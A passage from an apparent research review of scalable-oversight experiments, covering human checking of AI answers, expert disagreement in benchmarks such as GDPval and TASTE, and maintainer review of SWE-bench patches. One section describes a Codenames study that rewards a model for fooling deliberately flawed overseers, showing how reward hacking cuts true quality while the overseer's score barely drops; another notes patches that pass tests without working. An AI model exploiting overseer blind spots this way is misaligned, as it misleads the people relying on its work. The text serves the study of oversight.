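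Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, which resembles a single-round debate. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those participants did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. It is still the most encouraging result in the paper, because an oversight method is meant to catch the model's errors.

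Participants in Study 1 had a median of only seven minutes per question and couldn't look anything up. Conditions were much better in Study 2, for which the researchers paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read a long answer by GPT-4, then researched it online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written about its own answer.

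The lists didn't help. People with them scored 73% and people without them 74%, so neither group beat simple deference. Domain experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert. The study is therefore a fair test of this kind of help, but it doesn't show what a better critic could do.

More worryingly, participants were surer of the AI's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This held even in the later part of the study, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong argument can consist mostly of true statements, so a person who looks up four of its claims and finds them all correct will feel reassured, even though the fifth may be wrong. The participants' research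 still had some value, since their confidence in the AI's answer rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

An extra group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points against 4 for the people who saw only the AI's answer. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answer, and two scored 50% and 58%. This is weak evidence because the group was small and not randomly assigned, but the pattern is what one would expect if seeing an AI's answer moves everyone's accuracy towards the AI's, raising the scores of weak overseers and lowering those of strong ones.

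The same paper reanalyses the conversations from Bowman's experiment, in which people with a model did beat both people alone and the model alone. On the MMLU knowledge questions, longer conversations went with worse answers, the opposite of what we might expect if cross-examination explained the gain. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and a replication showed a larger gap. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this explanation, because harder questions probably also led to longer conversations.

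A rough calculation makes the suggestion more plausible. Bowman's participants scored 57.2% on their own, with four options per question. If people either know the answer or guess, that score means they knew about 43% of the answers. Someone who answers those questions and defers to the model on the rest, where it is right 57.2% of the time, would score 75.6%. Participants actually scored 75.4% with the model's help. People and models tend to know the same easy facts, which would lower the prediction, so the close match is partly luck. But participants could gain about that much without catching any of the model's mistakes.

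For the QuALITY stories, the same calculation gives 72.0%, while participants scored 76.8%. The reanalysis also found no link between the length of a conversation about these stories and its outcome. This fits with the participants' habit of looking up the model's quotations in the story. Checking a claim against a source that the model doesn't control is a more promising basis for oversight than asking the model again, because it may remain useful as models improve. People's advantage in knowing things that the model doesn't has been shrinking since the experiment.

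As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than simply reading a modern frontier model's own answer. Future experiments should include that comparison, as well as the score judges would get by always accepting the model's answer. Without these baselines, a method can look successful just because the model is good.

### Doing the task again

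Overseers can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring the AI's work and doing the job themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. In groups of three, they received 82 graded answers and a sample solution, and had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer, to check the AI's grading.

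Most of them started by grading every test again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that they didn't have time for this and that it saved no work, and many described the task as frustrating or boring. One participant blamed the layout, which looked like an ordinary stack of exams and brought back old habits. On reflection, the groups came up with better plans, in which they would look first at tests with zero or full marks, at unusual answers, or at students whom a grading error might cause to fail. They also wanted to know where the AI was least certain. When they designed their own software, two of the groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test so that users wouldn't feel obliged to check every one.

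Faas and colleagues ran design workshops with no comparison group and didn't measure how many grading errors anyone caught, so the workshops show what experts tend to do but not how well it works. Regrading may even have been the most accurate approach for the tests people got to, because marking an answer before looking at the AI's mark protects against confirmation bias. The ten people in Study 2 who worked without the AI's answer had similar protection.

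However, overseers can only redo work that they are able to do themselves, and redoing it takes about as long as doing it the first time. That is feasible for a teacher re-marking an exam, but a non-expert can't rewrite a legal analysis, and nobody wants to spend a day repeating what an agent did overnight. People in these experiments judged paragraphs, short programs, exam answers, arguments and, at the largest, whole-book summaries, which they checked in parts. None of them reviewed an agent's episode, with its hundreds of actions and files, where the pull towards either extreme could well be stronger. Researchers have tested AI monitors on records of such episodes, but a monitor's success is weak evidence of how well a person would cope.

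An overseer who avoids both extremes must choose what to check. The graders' plan to check borderline cases was sensible because they knew where a mistake would hurt a student. Someone overseeing an unfamiliar task has to get that knowledge from somewhere else, and the poor lists of points in Study 2 show that a model won't automatically supply it.

### Scoring the reason as well as the verdict

In most of these experiments, an overseer gets credit for rejecting bad work whatever the reason. A person who rejects a flawed proof because of a harmless typo scores as well as one who finds the false step. Someone who rejects half of all solutions at random will also get credit for half of the flawed ones, but will hardly ever name the actual error.

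To make stricter scoring possible, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked what was wrong with it. The researchers selected some of the flawed solutions for their difficulty. For others, they asked a model to introduce an error, and then experts checked the result and sometimes rewrote it.

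The marked errors matter especially for debate. If judges still pick the right side as the questions get harder, the honest debater may still be finding the real flaw, or both debaters may have started using bad arguments and the judge happens to prefer the better-sounding one. Experimenters can't tell which from accuracy alone, but they can by comparing the arguments with the expert's note. They can likewise check whether a critique persuaded the overseer with the real flaw or an imaginary one.

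Models tested as critics varied in performance by model and dataset, so a model that does badly on a dataset can act as the overseer for a stronger one. On some tasks, experts still beat the best models of the time, a gap that sandwiching experiments need. Models have since improved a great deal, so anyone using the material now would have to measure that gap again.

*FindTheFlaws* goes only part of the way towards open-ended work. The flaws in its solutions are serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong, so each solution has a clear verdict. Many faults in a report or a software feature are less decisive. For example, a report may omit a relevant study and still reach a defensible conclusion, and experts may disagree about whether the omission matters.

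### Overseers with known flaws

Experimenters can't choose which weaknesses to test when the overseers are human, so one group of researchers wrote the overseer as a small computer program and deliberately gave it flaws. They used a simplified version of the party game Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue and a partner tries to guess the "good" words on the table without picking a "bad" one. A language model gave the clues and a fixed program did the guessing, so the researchers could calculate any clue's true score exactly.

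Some overseers were lazy and didn't check all the good words, some were negligent and overlooked some bad words, and some were biased in how they compared words. The researchers then added two kinds of help. When the model had to list the words its clue targeted, the overseer no longer had to check all the good words, so laziness stopped mattering. When a second model pointed out bad words that the partner might pick first, negligence stopped mattering. Neither corrected bias.

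These matches follow directly from how the researchers wrote the programs. A more interesting part of the design deals with *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. An oversight method may succeed in one experiment only because the model never stumbled on the overseer's weak spot. To rule this out, the researchers paid the model extra for fooling the overseer:

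reward = overseer's score + α × (overseer's score − score from a flawless overseer)

At α = 0 this is ordinary training. The larger α is, the more the model gains from work that looks better than it is. If it still does good work when α is high, the oversight method is probably robust.

When the overseer had no help and overlooked one of the four bad words, setting α to 0.375 cut the true score by about 0.65 words per game, compared with a score of around three for good clues. The overseer's own score fell by only about 0.05, so an experimenter watching that number would have noticed almost nothing. When the model had to list its target words, the researchers needed a worse overseer and twice the incentive to produce a drop of about 0.3.

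The same pressure could be applied in experiments with people if a reliable reference verdict is available during training. This would be a harder test than checking whether overseers catch the mistakes a model happens to make. The game also suggests that the human weakness that deserves the most attention is misjudging evidence. A model can help an overseer who doesn't look everywhere by pointing to the right place, but it is much harder to help one who looks at the right evidence and misjudges it, as the participants in Study 2 did when a few true statements convinced them of a wrong answer.

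## How far experts agree about the same AI work

The Codenames researchers could calculate the true score of every clue, so they always knew how much an overseer had missed. Nobody can do that for a legal brief, a sales forecast or a research plan. The reference verdict on such work usually comes from an expert, and the easiest way to test its reliability is to ask a second expert to judge the same work.

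### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own past work, and a typical task takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled results, one of them by a human professional. They ranked the results and explained their ranking, spending over an hour on each comparison.

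Two experts who compared the same pair of model and human work agreed 71% of the time, under an unusual definition of agreement given in the appendix. A pair of verdicts scores 1 if they match, 0 if the experts prefer opposite sides, and 0.5 if only one expert calls a tie. A rate of 71% could therefore mean that experts prefer opposite sides in 29% of comparisons, or that they never do but only one of them calls a tie in 58% of comparisons. Presumably both kinds of disagreement occur.

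The agreement rate also depends on how often one side wins. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, beat the human only 12.5% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two experts who each ignored the work and picked the human's version seven times out of eight would agree 78% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's, so it should fall as models approach the human standard and rise again only once they clearly pass it.

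Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the level expected by chance. Patwardhan and colleagues considered such statistics less suitable because the experts' verdicts come in three ordered steps, although Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered scores. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name. Experts could therefore have agreed with each other just because they shared a like or dislike of AI writing.

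OpenAI then took the cases that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad its work was. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. That is about what we would expect from the 71% agreement rate. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If disagreements are equally common in both directions, about 15 of the 29 percentage points of disagreement fall among the losses, which is 24% of the losses. The true rate could be a little higher, because some of the new experts may have hesitated to overturn the first verdict. They evidently knew it, since the answer option included the words "Disagree with original expert grader".

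Experts judged GPT-5's losing work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, and usable but weaker than the human's in nearly half. An overseer who accepted the usable work would have made no mistake, so a researcher testing accept-or-reject decisions can't simply treat every lost comparison as faulty work.

### Research proposals, and what a filter throws away

Nobody knows how well a research proposal will turn out until someone carries it out, so experts have less evidence to judge it by. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 prompts. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

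The four then split into two pairs. Each pair spent about an hour discussing its disagreements for every five prompts, and everyone revised their scores. The two pairs didn't talk to each other, so each pair's verdicts could be used to check the other's. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched that of a researcher in the other pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
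|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

With 328 comparisons, the starting agreement rate of 53% can't be distinguished from chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% across all confidence levels. It rose only among strongly confident researchers, to 68%, which is the increase Baig and colleagues emphasise. Discussion alone didn't produce that increase, and it may mainly have helped people recognise which of their opinions deserved confidence. It did more than average two opinions, since averaging the confident researchers' original scores with their partners' gave only 57% agreement.

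The 68% figure comes from 58 comparisons and has a standard error of at least 6 points. It is also the highest figure in the table, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually a bit too high.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and they let no proposal appear more than ten times. That left 92 pairs, most of which compared proposals for different prompts. To check a pair, they drew a score for each proposal from outsiders, meaning researchers who hadn't discussed that proposal with the first researcher. Often no single outsider had scored both proposals, so the two scores could come from different people. The outside scores favored the same proposal as the first researcher in 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one outsider had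 scored both. The 77% could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs were dropped to meet the ten-appearance limit.

The filter left only 50 of the 135 proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 verdicts, another supplied 27, and four supplied none. A high score on the benchmark therefore partly reflects agreement with a few confident researchers about clear cases.

Discarding cases on which experts disagree is reasonable if the aim is a reference verdict that people can trust. Neither the overseer nor the experimenter learns anything when the overseer is marked wrong for disagreeing with an arbitrary verdict. But close calls are a normal part of an overseer's job, and this filter can't distinguish them from well-hidden faults. If one expert notices a fatal flaw in a persuasive proposal and the others miss it, the case is likely to look like noise, even though people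 want better oversight methods for such cases. Instead of discarding disputed cases, an experimenter could have a larger panel study them for longer and report the results separately.

The recorded discussions give some idea of how many disagreements a longer look would settle. Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. These make up about a third of the total, and careful reading and better information could settle most of them. Another 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, which only an experiment could settle. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, and more evidence might not settle those disagreements.

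### Disagreement with a direction

A larger panel cancels out many random errors, such as misreadings, but it does much less when experts apply different standards.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies by four language models to invented messages from people in distress. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor.

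Agreement was lowest on whether a reply was clear about the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist, Rater A, gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. But Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of all 360 replies, so these low scores had little to do with which replies Rater A gave a 4. In an interview, Rater C explained that a high score required the reply to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few replies did. Rater A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

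An average of 3 for these replies would match neither opinion. If more psychiatrists rated them, the average would depend on how many holding each opinion the researchers happened to recruit. An overseer who shared Rater C's standard would look far too strict when scored against Rater A.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is a real conflict of professional values that better measurement can't remove. That seems right for disagreement about which standard a service should adopt. But once someone has chosen the standard, whether a reply says that it comes from an AI is a very clear question. The experimenter has to choose the standard before scoring any overseers, and that choice isn't a medical finding.

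The evidence that the raters' philosophies explain their scores on the other scales is weaker. There were only three raters, and Jafari and colleagues are inconsistent about what a high score means on the two harm scales. They describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but later interpret Rater C's high harm scores as a sign that Rater C saw more harm.

Some disagreement is also legitimate. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier research on creative writing and research ideas, where low agreement can reflect real differences between readers rather than careless rating. In such cases it may be better to keep each expert's verdicts separate and ask the overseer to predict what a particular expert or client would want.

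### Asking experts a narrower question

Experts often disagree about whether to accept or reject a whole research paper. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed only somewhat more than they would have by chance. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so committees choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters of each other's choices.

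In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals into 2,960 separate criticisms. Then 45 scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. Two reviewers can both want to reject a paper for completely different reasons, which an overall verdict hides. On average, a second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the points that the first had raised. Reviewers don't write down everything they notice, so they might well have accepted many of each other's criticisms. But an experimenter who used one reviewer's list as an answer key could mark an overseer wrong for finding a real fault that isn't on it.

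High agreement on a narrow question can mean little if almost every item gets the same verdict. Two scientists who each labeled 90% of criticisms correct at random would agree 82% of the time. Experts can therefore show high agreement in an experiment where nearly all the work is sound, even if they rarely agree on which pieces are faulty.

Written standards can help experts agree. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts wrote editorial standards for judging sources, and two others who had not helped write them applied the standards to about 150 new items. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.83 on the type of source and 0.69 on the other standard, just above the 0.67 that researchers often treat as the minimum. In *NewsBench* (2026), agreement among experts was fairly low on a harder task, deciding whether a claim in a news report is true, so senior fact-checkers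 settled the final verdicts.

A later check suggests that the experts had also missed real problems. Senior fact-checkers looked at over 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI had marked false. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The AI had picked out these cases, so the experts' overall error rate must be much lower, but an overseer who caught the same problems would have lost points for it.

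Narrow questions can produce useful judgments even in philosophy. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects without an answer key. They argue that people can judge an argument more reliably than a conclusion. For example, philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, but most can see that an objection about infinite worlds doesn't apply to a version of the theory limited to finite ones. Raters scored each critique on seven scales, including how central the point it attacked was, how strong the attack was, and how much of the text was irrelevant.

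When raters differed widely, they discussed the case and could add a revised score. The research group Epoch AI reports that four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and that the dataset's creators estimate from this that the best achievable correlation with their ratings is about 0.85. That is a different measure from the 53% in TASTE, but it clearly shows much better agreement. Part of the reason may be that the raters worked closely together and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every critique. People who have argued about philosophy for years may also come to share standards that outsiders don't.

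### The ceiling on an overseer's score

Expert disagreement limits what an oversight experiment can detect. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a package of written procedures improved AI-generated plans and analyses for a lung cancer study. Two experts scored 21 results on a seven-point scale without knowing which ones were produced with the package. Results with the package scored 0.39 points higher on average, but the two experts' scores for the same result differed by an average of 0.67 points. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, was −0.15.

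Comparing 0.39 with 0.67 isn't a proper test, because an average over many results is steadier than a single score. The 95% interval for the improvement, from −0.04 to 0.90, is more informative, and it includes zero. The correlation also understates how closely the experts agreed. Their scores typically differed by two thirds of a point, which is modest on a seven-point scale, but if all the results are about equally good, the correlation can still be low because there are almost no real differences for the experts to agree on.

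With two-way verdicts, the effect of expert error is easy to calculate. Suppose each piece of work has one right verdict, and two experts each find it with probability q, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If they agree 71% of the time, q is about 0.82. Now score an overseer against one of these experts. If the overseer is right with probability r, again independently, the two match with probability

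match = rq + (1 − r)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + r(2q − 1)

A perfect overseer (r = 1) scores 82%, losing 18 points because of the expert's mistakes. Overseers with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score about 76% and 69%. The formula multiplies the real 10-point difference between them by 2q − 1, or about 0.65, which reduces it to 6.5 points.

| Agreement between experts | Accuracy of one expert, and score of a perfect overseer | A true 10-point difference appears as |
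|---|---|---|
| 53% (TASTE, unfiltered) | 62% | 2.4 points |
| 68% (TASTE, after discussion, strong confidence) | 80% | 6.0 points |
| 71% (GDPval) | 82% | 6.5 points |
| 77% (TASTE, final pairs) | 87% | 7.3 points |

If experts agree only half the time about which of two pieces of work is better, their ratings can't show a difference in quality. In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues compared AI-written proposals with rewritten human ones, and the raters agreed with each other only about half the time. The AI's proposals won about half the time, which would be remarkable if the raters could tell good proposals from bad, but Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to noise.

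In the simple model here, a second expert would match an expert's judgments 71% of the time, but a better judge than the experts can match them up to 82% of the time. An overseer who matches an expert 76% of the time may therefore look mediocre but would be right more often than the expert. This contradicts the common assumption that agreement between human labellers is roughly the upper limit on a program's score. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of programs that label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, started from that hypothesis.

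Using more experts raises the limit. If three independent experts are each right 82% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 92% of the time, and a true difference of 10 points then appears as 8.4 points.

All of this assumes that experts make mistakes independently, which they probably don't. Suppose every expert is wrong about the same 10% of the work because their whole field shares an error, and each is right about 80% of the rest. Any two experts still agree 71% of the time, but each is right only 72% of the time, so a perfect overseer graded against one expert's judgments scores 72%. An overseer who shares the field's error but is otherwise perfect scores 82%, so the experiment would rank the worse overseer first. Grading against the majority judgment of three experts would give the same ranking, with scores of about 80% and 90%.

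Shared errors of this kind always lower the accuracy implied by a given agreement rate, so two equally accurate experts who agree 71% of the time can each be right at most 82% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a similar limit for questions with any number of possible answers, assuming only that one labeller being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. With a large panel, the average labeller's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement rate, or 84% here. The agreement rate doesn't guarantee a comparable minimum accuracy.

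Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. If experts always reach the right verdict on 42% of the work and guess at random on the rest, they again agree 71% of the time, and a perfect overseer also scores 71%. The filter in TASTE would help a great deal with work like that. The formula also doesn't account for ties, so the 82% for GDPval is only a rough estimate, based on an agreement rate that gives half credit for a tie.

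The model fails altogether when there is no single right verdict. Suppose that for every task, 82% of qualified experts prefer one result and 18% prefer the other, each for good reasons. Two experts chosen at random would agree about 71% of the time without either making a mistake. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether experts disagree for this reason or because some are wrong, but asking the same person twice can help. The Twitter study had many labellers label some tweets a second time and found that people agreed with themselves more than with each other, with one exception caused by poor labelling. An expert who disagrees with a colleague but gives the same verdict again months later probably has a different standard, while one who contradicts their own earlier verdict was probably guessing.

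### Experts who only rule things out

Experts may also disagree because the work covers more than any one of them knows. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each expert only about their own field. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart.

In their method, each question has K possible answers and each answer belongs to one specialist. The experimenter picks a specialist at random and asks whether their answer is the right one. A "yes" gives the full answer. A "no" rules out one option, and the experimenter checks whether the AI chose it. A correct AI never chooses an option that a specialist has rightly ruled out, while a wrong one still avoids it by luck (K − 2)/(K − 1) of the time. If the AI avoids the ruled-out option in a share s of the questions,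 its accuracy is therefore

accuracy = (K − 1)s − (K − 2)

If each question has four options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The experimenter can calculate this without anyone knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the experimenter needs 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many to reach the same precision. That is about 3.9 times as many for the example above, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time. Yin and colleagues saw this problem in a test on Japanese company reports with 16 industries, where estimates from ruled-out options alone were very unstable. Combining them with a small number of full answers worked better.

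The researchers simulated the specialists in these tests by generating each "no" from an answer key, so they tested the arithmetic and not whether real specialists can reliably rule out answers. The formula also magnifies mistakes. With four options, if wrong rejections lower s by 2 points, the estimated accuracy falls by 6 points.

More importantly for open-ended work, the method needs a complete list of answers, exactly one of which is right. Yin and colleagues say that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. When a large service breaks down, for instance, the engineers for each component can say whether the fault is in their part. This works because everyone knows there is a fault and has a list of places it could be. A report, however, may have several faults or none, and the worst may be in how it combines findings from two fields, which no specialist is responsible for checking.

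An experimenter could instead have each specialist check their own part of the report, and accept the report only if nobody objects. But then false alarms add up. If five specialists each independently object to sound work 10% of the time, only 59% of sound reports are accepted.

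## Code that passes automated tests and then faces maintainers

Software seems to avoid the problem of experts disagreeing, because code can be checked automatically. A developer can write tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If the agent never sees the tests, they look a lot like an answer key, which reports and research plans lack.

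### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark of this kind, by filtering about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an *issue* (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and kept the 2,294 tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing.

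An agent receives the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the project's code from before the fix (438,000 lines on average). It has to produce a *patch*, a file that specifies which lines to change. The benchmark then checks whether the patch solves the problem by running the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. It also runs tests that passed both before and after that fix (a median of 51 per task) to check whether the patch has broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

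Some of these tasks were unfair or unclear. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks in 2024, with three engineers per task. It then selected 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

Hidden tests have clear advantages over four fixed options as an answer key. The agent can solve the problem in any way, guessing earns almost nothing, and nobody has to grade the result. But a developer wrote the tests to check one particular solution, so they can miss faults in a bad patch or reject a good one for lacking something the issue never mentioned. Asking a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, is one way to find out how often a passing patch is good enough.

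### METR's first comparison

An early attempt is *Research Update* (2025) from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI agents. It used 18 issues that developers of two large open-source projects had taken between 20 minutes and four hours each to resolve. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests, each for a different issue, and judged none ready to merge.

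Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar problems. In one, the reviewers thought the core function was wrong even though every test passed. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable, about a third of the average time the original developers took to do each of the 18 tasks from scratch.

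Four rejections out of four are weak evidence, because four in a row would still happen about 6% of the time if half of all test-passing changes were mergeable. The reviewers weren't maintainers of these projects, which have unusually high standards for documentation and testing. METR also didn't check how human work would have fared under the same review.

### Maintainers judge 296 AI pull requests

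METR fixed most of these problems in a larger study published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models on 95 issues. The main results come from the 265 pull requests that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected any that failed.

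The maintainers worked on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood before the human fix. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. It mixed the AI patches with 47 human ones that the projects had merged years before. METR acknowledges that the blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember an old patch or recognise an AI's style. Maintainers also saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

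The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had already merged them. On average, they rated these patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. Much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches that some maintainers require and others don't, although a project's standards may also have changed since the original merge.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Test scores need no such adjustment, because all of the human patches pass the tests.

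Before the adjustment, models scored on average 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The adjustment narrowed the gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). These two gaps imply the averages in the bottom row of the table.

| | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Maintainers accept, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| AI patches, average of five models | 57.6% | 22.7% | 33.4% |

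The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, which is 58% of their acceptance rate for human patches. METR concludes that roughly half of such AI patches would not be merged, even after allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

The adjustment is less precise than METR's error margins suggest, because they leave out the uncertainty in the human acceptance rate. That rate is based on only 47 patches, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The share of test-passing AI patches that fall short of the human standard would be 27% at the low end and 51% at the high end.

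Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones, a raw acceptance rate of 34% means that half of the patches are good. If they also accept 10% of bad patches, the same rate means that only about 41% are good. An experimenter using this adjustment should therefore include some patches with known faults as well as some that a project has accepted.

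### Reasons for rejection, and whether the gap is growing

Many rejected patches had poor code quality; for example, some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the code, and some didn't properly fix the issue even though they had passed every test. Functional faults like these are a more serious problem for the answer key than complaints about style, because the tests were supposed to catch them.

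The mix of faults varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without really working. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

The models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their scores on the tests. The standard error is 5.5, so this difference could easily be chance. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn it reversed.

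Even if the gap between a model's test score and the share of its patches that maintainers would accept is really growing, that wouldn't show that quality is falling behind. Suppose maintainers always accept 58% of the patches that pass the tests, after adjustment. As a model's test score rises from 40% to 80%, the gap grows from 17 to 34 percentage points, although a passing patch is just as likely to be mergeable as before.

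METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after maintainers comment on it. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The maintainers had no *continuous integration*, the automated checks that usually run on every proposed change, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests. This favoured the agents, since missing tests were the most common fault in the 2025 study.

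The human patches were also small, averaging about 17 lines, compared with over 500 in the 2025 study, where no AI pull request was mergeable. Longer changes involve more decisions that can go wrong, so they should succeed less often, but the studies also differed in their reviewers and their rules about tests. The newest model in either study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025.

### Maintainers' standards and the models of 2026

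The closest thing to a repeat with newer models grades code by maintainers' written standards instead of their verdicts. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed "blockers", faults that would stop them from merging a solution. Tests and other automatic checks cover some of the blockers, and a language model checks for others by reading the patch. A solution that fails on any blocker scores zero, and other solutions earn points for qualities such as readability.

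Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. One task asks for a new function that prints all of the program's warnings. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The output is the same either way, so no test of the output would catch this. But if someone later changes where the function sends its text, part of the warning will end up in the wrong place. The task's author counted this as a blocker.

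These scores aren't directly comparable with METR's because no maintainer read the individual solutions and Cognition designed the tasks to be difficult. The blockers include ordinary bugs, so the scores don't show how much of the shortfall is due to code that works but isn't good enough to merge. METR's 68% also suggests that a second maintainer of the same project would have chosen somewhat different blockers. The results will date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has already moved to version 2.0.

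### Correct code that fails the tests

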